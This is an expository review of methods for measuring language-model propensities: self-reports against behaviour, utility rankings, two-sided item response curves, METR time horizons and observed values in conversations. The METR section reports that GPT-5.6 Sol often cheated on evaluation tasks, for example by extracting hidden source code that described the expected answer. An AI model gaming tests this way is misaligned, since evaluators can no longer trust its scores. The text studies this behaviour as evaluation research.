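Broad traits may be the wrong thing to ask about. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, the best predictor of an action is the intention to do it, which depends on a person's attitude to the action, perceived social pressure and sense of control. The questions therefore name a particular action in a particular setting, such as turning over cards carefully in a card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

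The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks: the card game, sycophancy about moral dilemmas, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. The honesty task measured how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy and how that confidence changed when the model reviewed its answer. The implicit bias task measured how strongly a model associated social groups with stereotyped words. Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, built around contrasting policies, such as relying on independent judgment or deferring to others when uncertain. Using both versions with 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour for each model on each task.

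When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 across the card game, sycophancy and honesty, which is within the range found in people. The Big Five barely predicted behavior on these tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07. Of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait, 3 were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and 2 of those went in the wrong direction.

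The average of 0.40 excludes the implicit bias task, where the correlation was negative. Including it lowers the average to 0.25. In runs where models reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, they tended to give more stereotyped responses. Psychologists sometimes find a similar reversal in people who try hard to suppress a bias, so Kocielnik and colleagues regard it as consistent with theory. The reversal would still mislead anyone who took the self-reports at face value.

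The correlation also differed greatly between models, averaging 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a result for one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another from the same company.

### A common cause or a visible answer

A correlation between self-report and later behaviour within one conversation can arise in two ways. The same underlying feature of the model may influence both, which Kocielnik and colleagues call a common cause. Or the questionnaire may prime the behaviour, because the questions and the model's answers are now part of the context. A model that has just endorsed deferring to others may change its answer under pressure to match that endorsement, when it might not otherwise have changed it.

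Moving the task to a new conversation removes the questionnaire from the model's context. The correlation should then disappear if priming was responsible, but survive if there was a common cause. Kocielnik and colleagues kept the temperature, seed and system prompt the same in both conversations. They also measured how well behaviour in one setting predicted behaviour in the other (last column of the table).

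| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The sycophancy result is what we would expect from priming. Models' behaviour changed once the questionnaire was gone, but they described themselves fairly similarly in the two settings, with a correlation of 0.59, so unstable self-reports are not the main reason for the collapse. For implicit bias, behaviour was almost the same with or without the questionnaire, and the reversed correlation remained. Honesty was in between, and the card game gave a weak correlation in both settings.

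Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that self-reports and behaviour share a common cause where training has fixed the behaviour so firmly that a conversation hardly affects it. Their evidence is strongest for implicit bias and more tentative for honesty. Only 2 of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive average correlation between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations.

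However, the weights alone can't be the common cause, because they are the same in every run of a given model, and a constant can't produce a correlation between runs. The self-report and the behaviour, though they occurred in separate conversations, must both have responded to something that varied, such as the system prompt. This would resemble the if-then profiles that psychologists describe in people more than a fixed level of honesty.

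The scoring may also have affected the last column. In their main analysis, Kocielnik and colleagues adjusted the behavioural outcomes so that a positive score meant agreement with the policy in the questionnaire. If the last column uses these adjusted outcomes, a model that always behaved identically could still appear to vary with the policy, and its scores in the two settings would then be strongly correlated. This might also help explain the figure of −0.96 for Qwen3 235B on sycophancy. Removing the questionnaire should make the two behaviours roughly unrelated, and it is not obvious why it would make them almost perfect opposites. Comparing the unadjusted outcomes would show whether the adjustment produced these correlations.

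The researchers also tried to give the models a more stable identity by assigning each one 30 different characters. This made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the model and task combinations, but it did not restore their link with behaviour. Across separate conversations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy, and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. No model that had lost its overall correlation regained it. The simulated stories in *ANIMASK* showed a similar gap between self-description and decisions.

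The test in separate conversations is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how sycophantic a product will be, because users don't normally give a model a questionnaire before asking for its opinion. In a single conversation, the questionnaire could produce the behaviour it seems to predict, making the self-reports look more informative than they are. The separate test used short, single exchanges, so it may not apply to long conversations or to agents that use tools.

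Self-reports might still help in choosing between models, which is a different task from predicting how one model's behaviour varies between runs. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences between models' self-reports correlated with differences in their behaviour, though with 11 models this is only suggestive. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) is less encouraging. Its questionnaire, written for language models, covers traits such as deference, boldness and guardedness (including refusing too readily). Across the 25 models, self-described boldness, which includes originality, had essentially no correlation with outside observers' ratings.

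## Choices across scenarios: estimating a tendency and predicting new behaviour

A model that describes itself as cautious may still gamble, so evaluators can look at the options it chooses instead. Economists similarly distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from a person's choices, from stated preferences, which the person reports. Observing choices doesn't depend on the model describing itself accurately, and it avoids the rating scales that cause much of the response bias in questionnaires. But most of these experiments only describe a situation, so the model is still writing what it would do.

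Consistency in a model's choices should mean that they vary predictably with what is on offer, not just that they repeat. Suppose an evaluator repeatedly offers a model either $10 for certain or a 50% chance of a prize, raising the prize each time. A model with a steady dislike of risk might take the $10 until the prize reaches about $35 and gamble above that. This threshold should stay roughly the same when the options swap places, and it should help predict other decisions, such as whether the model recommends a cheap but unreliable supplier. A model that always picks option A also repeats its choice, but that choice doesn't depend on the prize.

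### Ranking hundreds of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this kind of order in the choices of 23 models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave the models two outcomes at a time and required them to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which they would prefer. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they presented each pair in both orders.

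If a model's preferences are coherent, one number per outcome, its utility, should account for the choices. Real choices are noisy, so Mazeika and colleagues used a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that a model prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

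where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If a horse has a mean utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the horse 84% of the time. If both variances are 1, it should do so only 76% of the time.

The random-utility model uses 1,000 numbers to describe choices between all 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. Attributing utilities to a language model is informative because so few numbers summarise so many choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger language models. Larger models also had fewer cycles in their preferences, such as preferring a horse to a kayak, a kayak to $10, and $10 to a horse. Choices made by coin toss would form a cycle in 25% of such triples, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%.

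The utilities also partly predicted answers in a different format. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether it named the option it had given the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time.

For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels. They also remained similar when the question followed a long, unrelated programming task. But many of the ranked outcomes differ enormously in value. An asteroid strike will rank below a kayak under almost any wording, so the correlation can be high even if choices between outcomes of similar value are unstable.

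### Whose preferences the ranking describes

A model could produce a coherent ranking just by predicting what most people would say, which is an ability. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, and suggested overlapping training data as the cause. Some of the increase in coherence may therefore come from larger models knowing more about common human preferences. A model that reliably chooses what most people would choose still has a tendency, but a less surprising one than the phrase "emergent value systems" suggests.

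The ranking may also belong to a persona. To map political views, the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only at 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The same weights can evidently produce very different rankings, so it is safest to attribute the ranking a model gives without such an instruction to its default persona.

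Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict utilities from a model's activations. In larger models, these utilities predicted the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. As with similar classifiers for grammar, this shows that the information is in the model but not that the model uses it to choose.

### Forced choices and the neutral option

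The most disputed result concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues measured utilities for saving different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

Comparing two curves gives an exchange rate. If $a$ is 1 for both countries and $b$ is 2.3 higher for the first, saving one person in the first country has the same utility as saving ten in the second, because $\ln 10$ is about 2.3. The researchers estimated that, for GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. They called such results "deeply ingrained biases" and noted that the model might deny this preference if asked outright.

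Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another. They used the same 11 countries and presented every pair in both orders. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair when a five-point scale offered it.

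Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences depend largely on how researchers ask about them. Their experiment doesn't fully replicate the original, as they acknowledge, because they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. They also compared only one life with one life, so the experiment can't show what GPT-4o would choose between ten lives and one.

The neutral answers don't rule out a bias either. An employer who says she has no preference between male and female candidates may still hire mostly men when candidates are equally qualified. "No preference" is also the socially approved answer, which post-training could easily teach a model to give. Both results fit the description that GPT-4o treats lives as equal when it can say so and leans towards certain countries when it must choose. Which of these behaviours matters depends on how the model is used. A system that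 must allocate scarce medicine can't answer "No preference", but it would normally have information about medical need, which the experiment left out.

*Utility Engineering* answers a related objection in an appendix, though it doesn't address Khan's experiment. When models were unsure, they often chose the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to choose A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have no neutral option. Averaging over both orders then gives each outcome 50%, which the random-utility model correctly treats as a tie.

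If that is right, a forced choice can reveal indifference, and a lean that remains after averaging needs another explanation. But an average of 50% doesn't prove indifference, because a model with a slight preference for one outcome and a strong habit of answering "A" would produce the same result.

The question is also ambiguous. It describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer. Someone who learns that ten people in a country have been saved from a terminal illness also learns that ten people there were ill. A model might respond to what the news implies about the country, in which case its answers would not measure how much it values each life.

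### Preferences that change with the format

Khan and colleagues also tested five models on milder questions about values. They took 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore easily mistake an effect of question format for a cultural leaning.

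In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated the rewritten letters. Requiring a reason with each rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role between hiring manager, career coach and job applicant. The researchers regard these roles as equivalent for judging a letter, but a manager and a coach might reasonably look for different things. Part of this variation may therefore be a sensible response to the context.

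These findings are compatible with the stable rankings in *Utility Engineering*, because opinions about religion or work are much more evenly balanced than the choice between a kayak and an asteroid. A model may have firm preferences between very different outcomes and hardly any between similar ones. In that case, an evaluator should report both the direction and the strength of each preference.

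### Stated values and choices in dilemmas

If weak preferences are the unstable ones, removing them should make a model's statements match its choices better. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this from 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To get stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values it put first. To get revealed preferences, they presented 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favoured different values, and ranked the values by how often the model chose actions favouring them. They measured the rank correlation between the two lists.

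| Stated preferences | Choices in dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies greatly between models |
| May answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" | Must choose | Much higher for many models |
| May answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" | May answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between its value rankings and its choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could give a neutral answer about its values. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of these questions, and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings. This suggests that the forced answers mixed a few firm priorities with many arbitrary ones, and that the firm priorities predict choices.

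The collapse in the last row is weaker evidence of a conflict between words and choices, because Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers here too, and some models gave almost nothing else. A model that was neutral in 98% of the dilemmas would leave only 60 decisive choices for ranking 16 values. A ranking based on so few choices would be mostly noise, so it would show little correlation with any other ranking.

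A neutral answer can also describe a tendency accurately. A model might put truthfulness above privacy when a patient's safety is at stake, and privacy above truthfulness when a neighbour asks for gossip. Its best answer to the abstract question of which value comes first would be "depends". No single ranking of the two values could represent this tendency, but an if-then profile would predict the model's choices well. Mahajan and colleagues recommend that evaluators include neutrality in their models of preference instead of discarding it.

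Economists value revealed preferences because buying something costs money, but a language model gives up nothing by answering an imaginary dilemma. All the experiments so far share this limit. Mazeika and colleagues class their own forced choices as mainly stated preferences, because the prompt asks directly what the model would prefer.

### Too little or too much of a tendency

A fitted list of utilities is also limited to the outcomes on it. It can predict a new choice between a horse and a kayak, but not a choice involving a bicycle if the bicycle isn't on the list. To predict behaviour in new situations, an evaluator needs a way to describe what each situation demands. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues provide one by extending item response theory from abilities to propensities.

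The usual curve rises with ability because more ability never lowers the chance of success. The curve for a propensity must rise and then fall. For example, only a model that is neither too cautious nor too reckless will correctly choose a 50% chance of $30 over a certain $10 or a 1% chance of $500.

Each question therefore has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and a model whose propensity $\theta$ lies between them will probably succeed. The curve multiplies two logistic functions, where $L(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$:

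$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{L\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,L\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{L(a'r)^2}$$

The first factor in the numerator is small when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second is small when it has too much. Here $r$ is half the distance between the limits, and $a'$ determines how steeply the curve falls.

Without the denominator, the product never rises above 39% when the slope is 1 and the limits are 0 and 1, which would mean that no model could reliably answer the question. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues show why this is wrong with a model that must choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red causes failure. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference for red does. The range of successful propensities is narrower in the first case, but a model that prefers blue should succeed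 every time in both. Dividing by $L(a'r)^2$ makes the highest probability exactly 1, whatever the distance between the limits.

The researchers also want success to be about 50% at each limit, as it is on the ordinary curve when ability equals difficulty. To achieve this they make the slope steeper for narrow ranges, starting from a base slope $a$:

$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

The question about the gambles has limits of −3 and 1 on a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk. Its half-width $r$ is 2, so with a base slope of 1, $a'$ is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The denominator is then $L(3.30)^2$, or 0.930.

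| Propensity θ | Factor for the lower limit | Factor for the upper limit | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.839 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.161 | 0.17 |

As the upper limit goes to infinity, its factor approaches 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary one-sided curve. An ability is then a special case of a propensity, one that a model can't have too much of.

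### From answers to an estimate

As with abilities, an evaluator estimates $\theta$ from many questions by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the model's pattern of successes and failures most probable. In an invented example, a model succeeds on one question with limits of −3 and 1 and on another with limits of −1 and 3, but fails on one with limits of −5 and −1.

| Propensity θ | Probability of success, success, failure |
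|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 × 0.54 × 0.46 = 25% |
| 0 | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.83 = 66% |
| 1 | 0.54 × 1.00 × 0.96 = 52% |
| 2 | 0.17 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 15% |

The pattern is most probable when $\theta$ is about 0.25. The failure rules out strongly negative values, which the success on the first question would allow.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues applied the method to 12 models and four propensities: favouring red over blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one knows nothing about). They wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each propensity and kept them easy, so that failures would reflect the propensity and not a lack of ability. Each question had two options that appealed to opposite extremes of the propensity and a third that was a poor choice for either. GPT-4.1 estimated each question's limits from a written rubric, so the estimates of $\theta$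 depend on its judgment.

Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on the risk scale, GPT-4o scored −1.34, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 1.10. On the curve for the gambles question, these scores correspond to success rates of about 63%, 99% and 49%, respectively. Llama 3.2 would fail by being too reckless and the 8-billion-parameter model by being too cautious, which an accuracy score alone would not show.

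### How well propensities predict new results

The researchers then tested whether propensities improve predictions of which questions a model will get right. They started with predictors that used 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands, based on Zhou and colleagues' scales. They then added ratings of the propensities each question demands. On 360 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable from the passage, adding ratings for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019. This question set is unusually well suited to testing that propensity, because a model that answers every question fails on the unanswerable half.

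Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore also used six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, including law school and college admission tests. When the predictors were trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.0015, which could be due to chance (p = 0.38). When they predicted results on a benchmark left out of their training, the gain was 0.019 (p = 0.0068), and 10 of the 12 models showed an improvement.

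A gain of 0.019 means that the predictor correctly orders about 19 more of every 1,000 random pairs of one question the model got right and one it got wrong. That is small compared with the loss of about 0.09 that Zhou and colleagues' predictors showed when they moved from familiar tasks to new benchmarks. A larger gain on unseen benchmarks is also plausible, because a predictor trained on the same benchmark can learn its peculiarities without using propensities.

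The p-value comes from comparing 12 models, several from the same families, on the same six benchmarks. It suggests that the gain would hold for similar models, but it doesn't show that the gain would hold on other benchmarks.

According to the method section, the researchers also left each model's estimated $\theta$ out of the comparison and added ratings of the questions, although $\theta$ matters most for a claim about a model. A predictor trained on one model's answers can learn that the model fails when a question calls for restraint, so the result suggests that such patterns carry over to new material. A more direct test would estimate $\theta$ from the specially written questions and use the two-sided curve to predict, without further training, where the model will fail on an unfamiliar benchmark.

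### What a system prompt can move

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also gave each model seven system prompts that asked for a propensity at levels from −3 to +3, and measured its level under each prompt. In most cases the measured level rose almost linearly with the requested level, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity.

A high correlation shows that the measured level rises steadily with the requested level, but not how far it rises. If a model's score went from −0.3 to 0.3 in equal steps while the requested level went from −3 to 3, the correlation would be 1. Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.95 for ultracrepidarianism, yet its score stayed negative even when the prompts asked for a positive level. A model's starting score and how much it changes with each step in the requested level are more informative than the correlation.

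The result also doesn't mean that prompts can set any tendency at will. These prompts named one trait, and the questions depended on that trait, so a model only had to follow a plain instruction. Mahajan and colleagues gave models a harder task by putting each model's own ranking of the 16 values in its system prompt before the dilemmas. This seldom brought a model's choices closer to its ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further away. Mahajan and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which system prompts improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

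Khan and colleagues also had little success when they told models to answer as a typical person from a given country. The models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another, or 1.9 times with software-optimised prompts. These ratios probably overstate the failure if the country figures are averages, because averages over many people tend towards the middle of a scale, while a model has to pick one answer.

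When a prompt changes a tendency, the measured level describes the model in that context. If a Llama model gambles because its system prompt praises risk, that is weak evidence about how Llama models behave in other products. The level measured without a system prompt is a better candidate for a property of the model itself, though having no system prompt is still one context among many.

Resistance to prompts is another possible sign of a disposition, because a tendency that persists against instructions can't come from them. But a model's behaviour may also stay the same because the model can't follow the prompt. Comparing results across propensities can help separate these explanations. NVIDIA's Nemotron had a correlation of only 0.12 for extraversion but at least 0.95 for the other three propensities, so it could follow prompts of this kind.

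That still doesn't prove that Nemotron resists changes to its usual level of extraversion. Only 4 of the 12 models reached 0.9 on this scale, compared with at least 10 on each of the others, so the questions or the prompts may be at fault. The evidence for resistance would be stronger if Nemotron's score also barely moved on a differently written test of extraversion where most other models' scores changed as prompted.

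Further training can change a model's default tendency. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The new questions came from the same pool of 373 outcomes, so most of them were probably new pairings of outcomes already seen in training. Any claim about a default tendency should therefore name the version of the model.

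### A battery that awaits behavioural tests

Four propensities, including a preference for red pots, can't describe a model very fully. In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released materials for measuring 28 propensities, with a rubric for each and 8,376 questions in total. They include risk aversion, the need for power, the Big Five, competitiveness, narcissism, and values such as tradition and security. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers specified ten contexts for each propensity, often high-stakes ones such as financial advice or cybersecurity.

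Each question has a correct option, an option that attracts a model too biased in one direction, and an option that is wrong for some other reason. Unlike the question about the gambles, each tests for only one extreme. For example, a model at −3 might fail a question that models at every level from −2 upwards would pass. An evaluator has to combine questions aimed at opposite extremes to find where a model lies.

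The only check so far is of the questions themselves. GPT-5.1 read each one with its rubric and estimated the range of levels at which a model should succeed, without seeing the intended range. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only six intended ranges, three for each direction of bias, used equally often. A rater that recognised only the direction, and always chose the middle range of the three, would give the intended range 33.3% of the time and be within one level of it every time. The detailed results suggest that GPT-5.1 also detected some differences of degree, but agreement between two language models about a question is weak evidence about how a third will behave.

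Romero and colleagues say that the check does not estimate any AI system's propensity, and that there is no independent standard for the right range. They also leave open whether some of the 28 entries on the list are distinct in AI systems. For example, the list separates a need for power from valuing power, as psychologists do for people. Nobody has yet validated the battery against behaviour.

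A useful way to validate the battery would be to score several models on it, use the scores to predict how the models will differ on tasks that don't resemble it, and check those predictions. If a model's score for risk aversion predicted how often it deletes files without a backup, a developer would learn something new from the score. The best subjects for such tests would be agents that use tools over many steps, where choices have consequences and earlier actions become part of the context. Romero and colleagues list both agents and stability over a conversation as future work.

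## Observations of agents on long tasks and of models in use

An agent repairing a program acts many times, and the result of each action becomes part of the context for the next, whereas a test question or imaginary dilemma ends with an answer. People who observe such work see situations that test designers would not have thought of. They may also see behaviour too rare to appear in a hundred test runs, and gradual changes such as persona drift.

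Researchers who observe models in use can't control what differs between cases. An experimenter can change one word of a prompt and keep the rest the same, but two jobs from ordinary use may differ in the user, the task, the harness and the model version at once.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed real tasks for the company's researchers. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for running finished models.

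The rise over time can't be credited to any one model, because models and harnesses can both change in seven months. The mix of jobs can change too. If half of a team's jobs were monitoring and half were writing that kind of code, these rates would give an overall success rate of 52%. If monitoring grew to four fifths of the jobs, the overall rate would rise to 68% without any agent improving. Researchers also decide which jobs to hand over, and they may keep the ones they expect an agent to fail.

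### Time horizons

Evaluators can regain some control by setting the long tasks themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a widely used measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The agent itself usually takes much less time.

The evaluation organisation METR maintains the measurements, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it makes them. The test has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. With task length on a doubling scale, the curve is

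$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 H-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $H$ is the horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $H$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 0.6, the agent should complete 77% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. This is the same curve as in item response theory, except that difficulty is measured by human working time instead of being estimated from the models' answers.

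A 50% success rate could mean that the agent is unreliable on every task of that length, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the others. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on each mixed task was 50%, two thirds of the variance in results would come from differences between tasks and one third from differences between runs. These figures are based on only six runs per task, though, and an agent with a 70% chance of completing a task will succeed six times out of six about 12% of the time.

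The horizon therefore depends on which tasks are used to measure it. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving these out lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, mostly because the model had done very well on some public machine-learning tasks. Those scores seemed legitimate. Errors in the human times also affect the horizon. By one estimate, correcting them would lower the horizons of the leading models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

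METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and software that can score the result, and agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its capabilities index. A model with a high general score can still fail at a particular job, especially when success depends on more than passing an automatic check.

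### Three ways to score a model that cheats

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had run in its standard harness.

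The estimated horizon then depended on how METR scored the runs in which it had caught the model cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Assumption about an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It would have failed |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have gone like the model's other runs on tasks of that length |
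| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | It would have succeeded |

METR usually applies the first rule, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. The rule is sensible for judging whether the model did what the task asked, but it is harsh as a measure of ability, because a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to do the work without it.

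Discarding the runs is fair only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. Suppose a model tries ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails one honestly and cheats on five. Discarding the five gives it a score of 80%. If it cheated only on tasks it couldn't solve, its honest score on all ten would have been 40%. Discarding also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval's upper end is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

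The last rule gives the model in this example 90%. That figure would be right if the model could have solved every task on which it cheated, or if the evaluator cares only whether the model obtains the required score by some means. Obtaining a hidden answer takes skill, but a different skill from writing the program.

If all cheating had been detected, the two extreme rules would give a lower and an upper bound on what honest attempts would have achieved. But undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. The largest figure also far exceeds the length of the tasks. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model passes most of the longest tasks available, the task length at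 which its success would fall to 50% has to be extrapolated.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

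On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, ability depends on how often a model succeeds when it is trying to do the task, and a model that looks for the answer key is trying to do something else. Sol's propensity to cheat therefore left fewer honest attempts from which to estimate its ability. Ability also affects how often a model cheats, since a model can exploit a flaw only if it can find one. A weaker model with the same inclination would cheat less often.

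To find out whether the model can do the work without cheating, an evaluator could close the loophole and run the task again. To learn about its propensity to cheat, the evaluator could keep the loophole and vary the instructions. More runs of the same tasks would not separate the two. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks can influence how often models cheat. If telling Sol plainly that exploits don't count reduced its cheating from, say, 30% of runs to 2%, the tendency would be real but would depend on the instructions.

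The problem persisted with later models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) said that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Values in real conversations

Most people use a chatbot for advice, writing or explanation, where there is no hidden test to exploit and often no correct answer. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied such conversations to find out what values Anthropic's Claude expresses. They began with about 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for some judgement beyond stating facts.

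A language model read each conversation and listed the values in Claude's replies. The researchers defined a value as any consideration that a reply stated or showed in deciding what was good or right. If someone asked how to deal with a demanding parent and Claude suggested limits on phone calls, the label might be "healthy boundaries". The method produced 3,307 different values, which the researchers arranged in a hierarchy. Because they did not start from a fixed list, they could find values that no questionnaire for people would have included.

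Some values, such as transparency, appeared across many kinds of conversation, while others were specific to particular subjects. Historical accuracy came up when users asked about controversial events, healthy boundaries when they asked for relationship advice, and human agency when they discussed the ethics of technology. Harm prevention tended to appear when Claude resisted what a user wanted.

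This looks like the if-then profiles psychologists use to describe people, and it comes from a far wider range of situations than any of the experiments on choices. It is less clear how much of the profile is specific to Claude, since almost any competent adviser would mention boundaries to someone with an overbearing parent, and accuracy to someone asking about a disputed massacre. To find out, researchers would need to send the same messages to several models and compare the replies. A difference that persisted across many messages would be evidence of a tendency in one model that the others lack.

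The results also depend on the users. Huang and colleagues found that Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. If twice as many people had asked for help with something cruel that week, the second figure would probably have been higher, even though the model would have been the same.

Anthropic chose the conversations, its model labelled them, and its employees interpreted the results. Outsiders could not easily repeat the work because the conversations are private. The labelling model might also have described replies in flattering terms, such as "thoroughness" where a human reader would have seen padding. The labels cover only what the replies expressed, and advice that praises honesty is weak evidence that the same model, working as an agent, would report its own mistakes, as the experiments comparing self-reports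 with decisions showed.

The observations are most useful for deciding what to test. If models regularly bring up healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice, an experimenter can test whether the pattern holds by writing fifty requests for such advice, varying the user's tone and wishes, and measuring how often the models bring them up in each version.

### When a model recognises a test

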